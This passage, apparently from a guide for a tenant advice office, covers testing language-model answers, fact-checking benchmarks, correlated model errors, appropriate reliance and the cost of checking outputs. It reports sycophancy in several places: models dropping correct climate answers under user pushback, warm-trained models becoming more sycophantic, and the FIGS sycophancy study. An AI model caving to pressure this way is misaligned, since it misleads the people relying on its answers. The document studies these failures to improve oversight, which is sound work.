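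| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

GPT-5.2 had a better median than Claude Haiku 4.5 but a worse mean, so more of its answers must have been very poor. The models almost never abstained. In examples from the Open Data Institute, Qwen3-32B told a pregnant woman that she could get a Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly said that adding an ex-partner to a birth certificate requires a court order.

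The scores may be too generous. A mean of 0.87 requires the reference answers to support at least 77% of Claude Haiku 4.5's claims on average. But the references are about 80 words long, and the model's answers contained nearly 17 more claims than the references did. Unless the answers were very repetitive, the judge probably accepted claims that the references did not contain. However, Majithia and colleagues report that the judge agreed well with people on a sample of 100 outputs. Even if the scores are accurate, they are not failure rates, because an answer can score 0.9 and still contain an error that makes a tenant lose her benefit.

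Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks in 2026, on topics such as voter ID and asylum support. Its staff scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance and not amplifying misinformation. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that the study covered five models. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report that seems to describe the same study, lists them as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

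Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. The most serious weaknesses were outdated facts and missing caveats about the UK's four nations. Asking the same questions daily is a good way to find answers that change overnight, but it provides little evidence about other questions. Asking 22 questions a day for ten weeks gives 1,540 answers per model. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.3, they would give about as much information about average accuracy as 71 independent answers.

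No product did best in every test. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest mean score on public services, but Claude was among the least accurate in Forum AI's news test. Grok was the least accurate in that test, but it ranked first in *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics* (Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues, 2026), for which experts rated eight free chatbots in 2025. Those ratings also covered neutrality, balance and tone. The tests used different versions of the products and different questions, so an office cannot use any of these rankings to choose a model for housing law.

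### Models as fact-checkers

Judging a claim is harder to test, because a model can accept false claims or reject true ones. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims in January and found that they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time. In August, NewsGuard and the US broadcaster NPR tested chatbots on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Tests that use only false claims measure how often a model catches them, but not how often it rejects true claims.

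Full Fact also tested models on claims that its reporters were about to debunk or correct. From February 2026, just before publishing each article, the reporters asked GPT-5, Grok 4 and three Gemini models a neutral question about the claim. Full Fact lists 39 major errors in five months, many of them about pictures and videos. For example, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real. A failure rate can't be calculated without the number of questions asked.

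Google and OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used developer channels instead of the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models tested were out of date, and that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. But Full Fact contacted Google only after finding the errors, so its articles may have been online for the model to find by the time of the retest. In the trial, every model that had accepted the Ryanair picture gave a corrected answer once the article appeared. The retest therefore doesn't show that the website would have debunked the claims when they were new.

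The models did not always correct errors. Two Gemini models continued to accept a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Grok corrected one error about Zohran Mamdani but then wrongly said that he was not the mayor of New York.

The quality of the evidence seems to matter more than the amount of reasoning. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025), DeVerna and colleagues had 15 models judge more than 6,000 claims that the American site PolitiFact had already checked. Reasoning helped very little, and web search helped only moderately, even though PolitiFact's verdicts were online. Giving the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles more than tripled their average score. These summaries nearly reveal the verdict, so the experiment shows how much depends on finding the right page, but not how well models weigh conflicting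 evidence.

A model also has to judge the statement it was given. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 models on 13,000 questions. Some asked "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where the answer is yes even if X is false. GPT-4o answered 98% of these correctly when the belief was true but only 64% when it was false, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from over 90% to 14%. The models seem to have corrected the belief instead of answering the question. They did much better when the belief belonged to someone else, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are now old. A caseworker could still run into the problem if she asks whether a tenant told the council that the deposit was protected, and the model instead tells her whether the deposit was protected.

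### Why the share of false claims matters

Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. How much a caseworker can rely on its warnings depends on what share of the claims she gives it are false. The table shows the results for 1,000 claims.

| | 5% of claims are false | 50% of claims are false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 45 of 50 | 450 of 500 |
| True claims wrongly flagged | 95 of 950 | 50 of 500 |
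| Warnings that are right | 45 of 140 (32%) | 450 of 500 (90%) |
| Passed claims that are false | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |

If q is the share of claims that are false, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of warnings that are right is:

d × q / (d × q + f × (1 − q))

The checker is 90% accurate in both columns. When few claims are false, most of its warnings are wrong, but a claim it passes is almost certainly true. When half the claims are false, its warnings are usually right, and one in ten of the claims it passes is false. A useless checker can also have high accuracy. If 5% of claims are false, a program that passes every claim is 95% accurate.

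A supplier's test with equal numbers of true and false claims would suggest that 90% of warnings are right, but an office that checks mostly true statements would find that two-thirds are wrong.

### Why a second opinion may add little

A caseworker who doubts a model's verdict on a claim might ask a second model, but their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model gets 12% of true-or-false claims wrong. If their errors were independent, they would agree on about 79% of claims, and only 1.8% of those shared verdicts would be wrong. If they are both wrong on 7% of all claims, they agree on 90%, and 7.8% of the shared verdicts are wrong, compared with 12% for either model alone.

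Different language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random from the three wrong options, they would have agreed 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

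Full Fact's trial shows the same pattern. Its list contains 33 entries for mistakes made before an article appeared, and in 17 of them more than one of the five models was wrong. In 12, models from different companies gave the same wrong answer. The list leaves out claims that every model got right, so it cannot show how strongly the models' errors are correlated. Models learn from much of the same text, and when they search, they may find the same bad page. One Gemini model supported a false statement about King Charles with links to the kind of fake news articles that Full Fact often debunks.

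Asking the same model again is weaker still, because it will repeat any error it makes consistently. Challenging the model can also lead it to abandon a correct answer. In a study backed by UNESCO and University College London, all 15 models eventually gave up accurate answers about climate change when users pushed back, according to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026). A model that changes its verdict after "Are you sure?" may be responding to the user's doubt rather than to the law.

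Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. In the example with shared errors, the two models disagree on 10 of every 100 claims, and the first model is wrong on 5 of those 10. Checking the 10 by hand would catch 5 of the first model's 12 errors. When the models agree, the caseworker needs a different source of evidence, such as the current official guidance, to confirm the verdict.

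### Testing the advice office's claim checks

The office could draw 200 claims at random from its recent files, about two months' work, along with the documents caseworkers attached. Two caseworkers would separately decide whether each claim is true under current law, and record the source, its date and the nation it covers. The model would then judge each claim in a new chat. The table shows illustrative results.

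| | Model's verdict: false | Model's verdict: true | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim is false | 42 | 8 | 50 |
| Claim is true | 16 | 134 | 150 |
| **Total** | **58** | **142** | **200** |

The model misjudges 24 claims, or 12%. It catches 84% of the false claims and wrongly flags 11% of the true ones. As a result, 72% of its warnings are correct, and 5.6% of the claims it passes are false. If the telephone helpline used the same model and half of its callers' claims were false, 89% of the warnings would be correct, but 15% of the passed claims would be false.

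The 8 false claims that the model passed deserve the closest look, since a tenant who wrongly believes that her landlord can evict her next month may leave a home she could have kept. The model missed 8 of 50 false claims, which gives a Wilson interval of 8% to 29% for its miss rate. The office could narrow this interval by adding false claims from older files, as long as it rechecks them against current law and leaves them out of the overall failure rate.

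A random sample may contain few claims about rules that have changed, so the office should test those separately. For each recent change, it could write one claim stating the old rule and another stating the new one. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, and one that accepts only the old rule is out of date. The office could also reply to some correct verdicts with "The landlord's solicitor disagrees" and count how often the model changes its verdict.

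Finally, the office could recheck the 200 claims with the current official guidance in the prompt. Suppose this corrects 12 wrong verdicts and makes 2 correct ones wrong, which cuts the failures from 24 to 14. If the guidance made no difference, 14 changed verdicts would split at least this unevenly only about 1% of the time, so the office would have good reason to include the guidance in every claim check.

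## Find out whether people rely on the model in the right places

The advice office's model gives the wrong verdict on 12% of claims. Fewer of those mistakes reach tenants if caseworkers overrule the model when it is wrong and follow it when it is right, which researchers call appropriate reliance.

The share of answers that people accept does not measure whether they rely on the model in the right places. Suppose a caseworker reads 100 of a model's true-or-false verdicts, 88 right and 12 wrong, and accepts 88 of them. Her acceptance rate matches the model's accuracy, but she may have rejected 10 of the right verdicts and accepted 10 of the wrong ones. Rejecting a right verdict produces a wrong answer, so she would end up with 20 wrong answers, compared with 12 if she had accepted everything.

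### Recording answers before and after the advice

To measure how a model's advice changes people's answers, researchers ask each person a question, show them the model's answer, and let them revise their own. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) calculate two rates from the results. The first is how often people switch to the model's answer when their first answer was wrong and the model's is right. The second is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the model's is wrong.

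The table shows how the caseworker might have reached her 20 wrong answers.

| Model's verdict | Her first answer | Claims | Her final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 68 | 68 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **80** |

Both rates are 50%, so when she and the model disagree, she switches half the time whether or not the model is right, which is no better than chance. In 8 of the 10 cases where she accepted a wrong verdict, she had already made the same mistake herself. Schemmer and colleagues leave such cases out because the advice changed nothing. An office should still count them, because a reviewer can't catch the model's mistakes if she makes the same ones.

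Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 200 people, who had to spot fake hotel reviews. Half the advice they received was wrong by design. Without explanations, participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. Because these rates are so close, participants seem to have been reluctant to switch at all, rather than good at spotting errors. The researchers, however, took the 71.9% of cases in which participants resisted wrong advice as a sign that people could recognise it.

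Asking people to answer a question before they see the model's answer may change how they behave, because it makes them think about the question first. In ordinary work, they might see the model's answer straight away. Of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), 20 used this method, so they may underestimate how often people accept wrong advice in practice.

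Watching what people do is a better way to measure reliance than giving them questionnaires. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they would rely on the system did follow its advice more often, but their answers explained only 18% of the variation in behaviour. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes mismatches in both directions. Some people say they trust a system but don't use it. In one study, people said they trusted AI less than human advisers on moral questions, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either.

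### How people guess where a model will succeed

People also choose which questions to give a model, often by generalising from a few answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such generalisations. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they left it unchanged. They revised it more often after seeing a wrong answer than after seeing a right one.

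When people misjudge what a model can do, a better model can give them worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but not basic calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But someone who sees it solve an advanced problem may also give it basic ones, and get more wrong answers than someone who uses the first model only for arithmetic.

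Vafa and colleagues trained a program to predict people's guesses about whether a model would be right, then compared its predictions with how eight models performed. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if people use a model whenever they think it has at least a 50% chance of being right, but worst if they require 99%. But at 99% all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more.

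Those models are now outdated, but the difficulty remains. On *Humanity's First Exam*, the best recent models usually failed only one prompt in a family of four similar ones, so a person who saw three right answers could easily be wrong to trust the fourth.

People who misjudge a model's limits can do worse with it than without it. In a 2023 experiment, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave realistic tasks to 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On tasks that suited the model, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better work. On a business problem designed to be beyond the model, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants working without it. Newer models might well solve that problem, but the experiment still shows that skilled professionals can be misled by plausible advice.

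Readers in Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study also overlooked wrong answers, and recent evidence suggests that people still do. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants given wrong advice without an explanation correctly overruled it only 40.0% of the time.

### Long explanations and warm language

Readers have to judge an answer partly by how it is written, which can mislead them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to read explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimate the chance that each answer was right. People's estimates scored about 0.59 to 0.60 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored 0.75 to 0.78.

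In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination between the two was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. This finding is harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models answered with low confidence. Participants who expected the models to do as well as they do on an ordinary set of questions would have been too optimistic, even if they knew the models well.

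A warm tone may also make a model's answers less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on real conversations in which they had rewritten the model's replies to sound warmer. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions and by 7.4 points on average across four tests. When the user expressed sadness, the average gap between the warm and original models widened to 11.9 points. With one exception, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so an office that looked only at those tests could miss the problem.

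Researchers disagree about the cause. In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on similar conversations without changing the tone of the replies. On several tests, accuracy fell at least as much as it did after warm training. One model's accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell from 49% to 35% after training on the unchanged replies and to 44% after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues mainly blame the mismatch between casual conversations and test questions.

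But Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of their models on replies rewritten in a cold style, and those models' error rates changed little or fell. These models were larger than the ones Shi and colleagues trained, and small models may lose more from any extra training, so both effects could be real. Neither study measured whether readers relied more on warm answers, so they are evidence only about models' errors.

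An office usually changes a model's tone through standing instructions rather than by training it. Ibrahim and colleagues found that instructions to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training. Shi and colleagues found that an instruction to be warm cut GPT-4o mini's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 73% to 62%, but raised a small Llama model's mathematics score. The office should therefore rerun its tests when it changes the tone.

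*FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Instructing the models to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight, but most then failed more often to give users reassurance they deserved. Of the sycophantic failures, 94% came after the model's first reply, so a test with one question per chat would miss most of them.

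### How people question answers in real conversations

Participants in experiments are told to judge each answer, which ordinary users don't have to do. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, from conversations between 2023 and 2025. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to something that could be checked. In 28.7% of those replies, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. In the rest, the user carried on without visible doubt.

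Users questioned answers much more often in some conversations than in others. In the tenth of longer conversations where users were most sceptical, they questioned at least 71% of the answers. Such conversations were more common when users wanted technical help than when they wanted help with writing.

The answers often sounded better supported than they were. Biswas and Lin's software found appeals to research, reports, experts or other authorities in 31.9% of answers, but web links in only 1.33%. A small sample check suggested that about a third of the detected appeals were false alarms. Excluding those, appeals still outnumbered links by about 16 to 1. A caseworker who reads "according to official guidance, the landlord must give two months' notice" has no source to open unless the model also supplies the page.

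The 28.7% does not show whether people question too little, because Biswas and Lin did not assess which answers were right, and someone who silently looked up the law would count as accepting the answer. Asking the chatbot "Are you sure?" also counts as questioning, though it is not an independent check. Analysis Group (2026) describes a review by O'Laughlin, Blanchard and Garvey that distinguishes between doubting an answer, verifying it and using it. An office should make the same distinction, because a caseworker can doubt an answer and still use it without checking.

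### Comparing remedies

Researchers have tried several ways to help people rely on a model in the right places.

| Remedy | Evidence of benefit | Cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the answer | Small or mixed | Can make wrong answers more convincing |
| Stating uncertainty | Better estimates of which answers are right, but no better decisions | Needs a confidence measure that separates right answers from wrong ones |
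| Giving sources | Can help people find errors | Takes time to read, and weak sources can reassure people |
| Requiring a first answer | Reduces acceptance of wrong advice | Adds effort to every case |
| Showing the failure rate for each task | Little direct evidence | Needs up-to-date tests of each task |

In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people switched to right advice 38.9% of the time when explanations highlighted the words that had influenced the model, compared with 29.6% without the explanations. Their resistance to wrong advice did not clearly change. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples made people more likely to follow right advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised appropriate reliance by only 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how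 the system presented its advice. People overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results conflict less than they seem to. If an explanation makes people accept more advice of every kind, it will help when most of the advice is right and do harm when much of it is wrong. If a test reports only overall accuracy, readers could mistake the improvement for better judgement. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concludes from earlier experiments that explanations have rarely produced appropriate reliance and have sometimes reduced it.

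**Uncertainty statements.** Steyvers and colleagues used their data to simulate a model that said it was unsure only when its internal confidence was low. People's estimates of its accuracy improved, but their own answers did not. Most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, so a caseworker who can look up the law might benefit more. Raees and Papangelis also list showing a model's uncertainty among the remedies that did not affect appropriate reliance. In real conversations, Biswas and Lin found only a slight link between uncertain wording and users asking for support.

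Biswas and Lin cite one experiment in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and another in which citations raised trust even when their support was weak. The benefit of providing sources therefore depends on whether people open them and whether they support the claim.

Raees and Papangelis classify "cognitive forcing", which includes making people answer before they see the advice, as helpful, but they don't report how large the effect is. The extra time is easier to estimate. If a caseworker needs five minutes to form a first answer, doing so for 100 claim checks a month takes more than eight hours.

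Showing people how often a model fails at each task is a promising idea because they could use test results instead of generalising from a few answers. Raees and Papangelis do not include it in their list of common remedies. For example, the office could show caseworkers that the model fails at 2% of checks on notice periods when the tenancy agreement is in the prompt and 18% when it is missing. Caseworkers still wouldn't know which answers are wrong, and they might stop checking the 2% group altogether.

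Most of this evidence comes from people unlike caseworkers. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had novice participants and 7 used simulated AI. Professionals may catch more errors, though the consultants' results are a reason not to assume so.

### Testing the caseworker and the model together

When a person is the safeguard, an assessor has to measure the failure rate after that person's review. If a share e of the model's verdicts are wrong, and the caseworker overrules a share c of the wrong ones and a share r of the right ones, the final error rate is:

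e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × r

Suppose she overrules 40% of the model's wrong verdicts and 5% of its right ones. With 12% of verdicts wrong, her reviews correct 4.8 errors in every 100 claims but introduce 4.4 new ones. The final error rate is 11.6%, barely lower than the model's own.

The office could test this with 400 of the model's verdicts, 100 of them wrong, on claims whose correct answers it has already established. Caseworkers who did not prepare those answers would review the claims under their usual time pressure. For half the claims, chosen at random, they would see the model's verdict straight away. For the other half, they would give their own answer first. The table shows illustrative results.

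| | Verdict shown straight away | Caseworker answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts overruled | 20 of 50 (40%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Right verdicts overruled | 6 of 150 (4%) | 9 of 150 (6%) |
| Final error rate if 12% of verdicts are wrong | 10.7% | 10.1% |
| Average time per claim | 3 minutes | 8 minutes |

When caseworkers answer first, they accept a third fewer of the model's wrong verdicts, 4.8 per 100 claims instead of 7.2. But they also overrule more of its right verdicts, so the total number of errors hardly changes. Letting them look up the law before overruling the model might reduce both kinds of error, and the office could test that in the same way.

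A quarter of the verdicts in this test are wrong, about twice the usual share, so caseworkers may be more alert than in ordinary work. To check, the office could tell staff that it will occasionally plant a wrong verdict among their real cases, then count how many they catch. Someone would have to correct each planted error before anyone acted on it.

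## Decide which outputs to use, check or produce by hand

If caseworkers check every output, they lose much of the time the model was meant to save. If they check nothing, the advice office uses about 53 bad outputs a month. For each task, the office can compare the expected cost per output, meaning the average over many outputs, of three options:

unchecked = failure rate × loss per failure

checked = cost of check + failure rate × share of failures missed × loss per failure

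by hand = labour + human error rate × loss per failure

The table applies these formulas to the office's four tasks, using illustrative figures in US dollars. The cheapest option for each task is in bold.

| Task | Failure rate | Loss per failure | Cost of check | Share caught | Unchecked | Checked | By hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 4% | $50 | $5 | 80% | **$2.00** | $5.40 | over $10 |
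| Letters | 6% | $100 | $2 | 90% | $6.00 | **$2.60** | over $10 |
| Calculations | 3% | $1,000 | $10 | 90% | $30 | **$13** | $35 |
| Claim checks | 12% | $500 | $20 | 90% | $60 | $26 | **$25** |

The $35 cost of doing a calculation by hand is $25 for labour plus $10 for the 1% chance of a $1,000 error. The $25 cost of answering a claim by hand is $20 for labour plus $5 for the 1% chance of a $500 error. Checking a claim costs as much as the labour of answering it from scratch, because the caseworker has to look up the law either way.

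Benefit calculations have the lowest failure rate, but they still need checking because their failures cost the most. Choosing the cheapest option for each task would cost the office $5,580 a month, compared with $7,380 for checking everything and $11,800 for checking nothing.

These sums assume that fixing the errors caseworkers catch adds no cost, which is optimistic. *Stop Chasing AI Speed*, an article by the office software company Workday, estimates that rework takes up about 37% of the time AI saves. If fixing a bad letter cost $20, the cost of checking would rise from $2.60 to $3.68 per letter, which is still less than $6.00.

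### The failure rate at which checking pays

Let p be the failure rate, L the loss per failure, c the cost of a check and s the share of failures it catches. Checking is cheaper than unchecked use when:

c + p(1 − s)L < pL

Subtracting p(1 − s)L from both sides leaves c < psL, so checking pays when:

p > c / (s × L)

For summaries, the break-even rate is 5 / (0.8 × 50), or 12.5%. The next table compares each task's break-even rate with the 95% interval from the office's tests.

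| Task | Break-even rate | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 12.5% | 4% | 2.0% to 7.7% |
| Letters | 2.2% | 6% | 3.5% to 10.2% |
| Calculations | 1.1% | 3% | 1.6% to 5.6% |
| Claim checks | 4.4% | 12% | 8.2% to 17.2% |

The whole interval for summaries is below the break-even rate, so at these costs the office can use the summaries unchecked even if the true failure rate is nearly double the measured one. The other three intervals are entirely above their break-even rates.

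The choice between checking claims and answering them by hand is much closer. The two cost the same at a failure rate of 10%, which is inside the interval. With current official guidance in the prompt, the failure rate was 7%. At that rate, a checked claim costs $23.50, which is less than answering it by hand.

The office can also make different decisions for different cases within a task. When the tenancy agreement is in the prompt, the model fails on 2% of claims about notice periods. This is below the break-even rate of 4.4%, so caseworkers could use those answers unchecked. Without the agreement, the model fails on 18%, and working by hand is cheapest.

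Other fields use similar rules. In 1986 the statistician W. Edwards Deming advised factories to inspect every item if the defect rate was above the cost of inspecting an item divided by the cost of letting a defective one through, and otherwise to inspect none. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads financial documents. It warns that reviewers differ in skill, that cases may have to wait for review, and that reviewers can introduce errors.

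Evidence that a task no longer needs checking can take a long time to collect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses the rule of three to decide when checking can stop. The office would need about 270 calculations in a row without an error, or nearly three months' work, before it could stop checking them.

### What checking costs in practice

Checks of benefit decisions can be quick. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) cites a case study of one US state that checks decisions about SNAP, the national food-benefit programme, before paying. Experienced caseworkers took under 5 minutes to check a household's income, and timing exercises suggested that a broader check would take about 7.5 minutes. At the $40 an hour Chohlas-Wood assumes, the broader check costs $5, and the advice office's $10 pays for 15 minutes per calculation.

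Checks may cost even less if software shows the checker where to look. Chohlas-Wood simulated a language model that flags possible mistakes in caseworkers' decisions. In the median state, choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with the model's flags. But Chohlas-Wood assumed that the model flags 80% of the errors visible in a file and that a flag takes half as long to check as an ordinary part of a case. Nobody has yet shown that a real system works this well.

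People make errors too when they do the work by hand. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) reports a SNAP payment error rate of 10.62% for the 2025 fiscal year, counting both overpayments and underpayments. This rate isn't comparable with the advice office's 1%, because it is a share of the money paid rather than of decisions, and some of the errors arise because households leave out information. But it is a good reason to measure human error instead of assuming it is zero.

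Longer documents take longer to check. Lijo calculates that, because of the time review took in GDPval, GPT-5 could make the work at most 3.6 times as fast, even if fixing its errors took no time. In *Editing with AI* (2025), doctors rated writing replies to patients from scratch as the most demanding method, but they had to scan long answers for problems when editing AI drafts, and one described "a maze of information". Making drafts shorter might save more checking time than making them better.

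Reviewers can check fewer outputs when a tool gives useful confidence figures. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services. When a tool gave no confidence figures, reviewers had no basis for skipping any output and had to check all of it. When it cited sources and gave confidence figures, they needed to check about 49%, which kept the remaining errors within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 set-ups. Having the tool check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but took more than twice as long as the plain version and met the limit in only 16 set-ups. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so an office with poor scans would probably have to check more.

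A cheap check can be a false economy if it misses many errors. The $20 claim check covers half an hour of looking up the law. In the office's test, caseworkers who saw the model's verdict immediately took only 3 minutes, but 10.7% of their final answers would be wrong. If each wrong final answer costs $500, the total cost of review and errors is about $56 per claim, barely less than the $60 with no review. The total is also about $56 if caseworkers answer before seeing the verdict, which took 8 minutes.

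### Where averages mislead

The $50 average loss for a bad summary may be far too low if a rare failure is disastrous. In the office's test of 300 summaries, one of the 12 failures left out a court deadline. Twelve failures at an average of $50 come to $600, so the estimate includes at most $600 for the missed deadline, even if the other 11 failures cost nothing. If a tenant lost her home because of it, the true loss would be many times that.

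If the loss were $20,000, one such failure in 300 summaries would add about $67 to the expected cost of each summary, so a $5 check that catches 80% of these failures would be well worth making. A single case is weak evidence of how often they happen, but the check would save more than it costs even if the failure rate were about 0.06%, the bottom of the 95% interval. The office should therefore use summaries unchecked only for documents that cannot contain such a deadline. For court letters, a caseworker should copy the dates from the original.

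The result also depends on whether the office counts other people's losses. A wrong benefit calculation might cost the office $40 for an hour of staff time and the tenant $1,000. If the office counted only its own $40, an unchecked calculation would have an expected cost of $1.20, and a $10 check would look wasteful. The tenant would bear nearly all of the risk without having agreed to it.

Lijo applies similar reasoning to the management consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem beyond its ability. They finished about 7 to 12 minutes sooner on average than those without it, but were wrong more often. Using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could correct a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. A client who had acted on the advice might have needed far longer to correct the mistake.

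Failures can also fall mostly on one group. If most of the bad summaries are of documents in Polish, an average failure rate of 4% understates the risk to Polish-speaking tenants. The office should look at how failures are distributed before it decides that a task needs no checks.

**Careless checkers.** By the office's figures, checking letters, calculations or claims isn't worthwhile if caseworkers catch fewer than a third of the errors. Caseworkers may become less thorough without noticing. One who finds nothing wrong in 30 letters has a good reason to skim the next. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a shallow review is a rational response when the consequences of a missed error feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful.

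Lijo tested how a checker's beliefs affect its thoroughness. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs containing nine figures from company accounts and could look up each figure. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained a planted error. When the instructions gave the true rate, the model missed no wrong figures. When they gave the rate as 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs still had a wrong figure after review. Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the error.

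This experiment illustrates why an out-of-date failure rate can be dangerous, though it is not direct evidence about people. Lijo's mathematical model also predicts that people will check less as a language model improves, so the number of errors that get through may not fall until the language model is good enough to use unchecked.

### When to test again

When any part of the service or its use changes, the office should retest whatever the change could affect.

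| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model | Every task, and the usefulness of its confidence figures |
| New standing instructions or settings | Every task that uses them |
| New search source | Claim checks and any letters that cite the law |
| New group of users | The mix of tasks, and a sample of requests as those users type them |
| New judge | The judge's detection and false alarm rates, using outputs that people have already graded |
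| New law | The answer keys, then the tasks that depend on them |

Some changes happen without the customer's knowledge. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults that made Claude's answers worse while the models' names stayed the same. The first began on 5 August, when software sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer prompts. A routine change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Some users were affected more than others because their follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. The second fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third sometimes made the software discard the most probable token.

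Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. The company also admitted it had relied too heavily on noisy tests, and that privacy controls limited which conversations its engineers could inspect. It promised more sensitive tests and continuous testing of the systems customers use.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes similar problems caused by three changes to its coding product in March and April 2026. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some conversations, and a new instruction limited the length of its replies. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm from that instruction, but it lowered scores by 3% on one test in a broader set run later. None of the changes affected developers who used the same models through Anthropic's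 programming interface. An office therefore needs to test the product its caseworkers use, not just the model behind it.

On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation into "degraded performance". The initial notice gave no cause and did not specify whether answers were worse or only slower. Such notices are a good reason to run a few tests, but an office can't count on getting one.

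### A monthly routine and a stopping rule

The office could keep 40 graded cases, ten for each task, and run them every week in the product its caseworkers use. Because the cases stay the same, a sudden change in the results probably comes from the service. The test would reveal a large change but could easily miss a small one. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests at random has only about a 27% chance of affecting any of the 40 cases in a given week.

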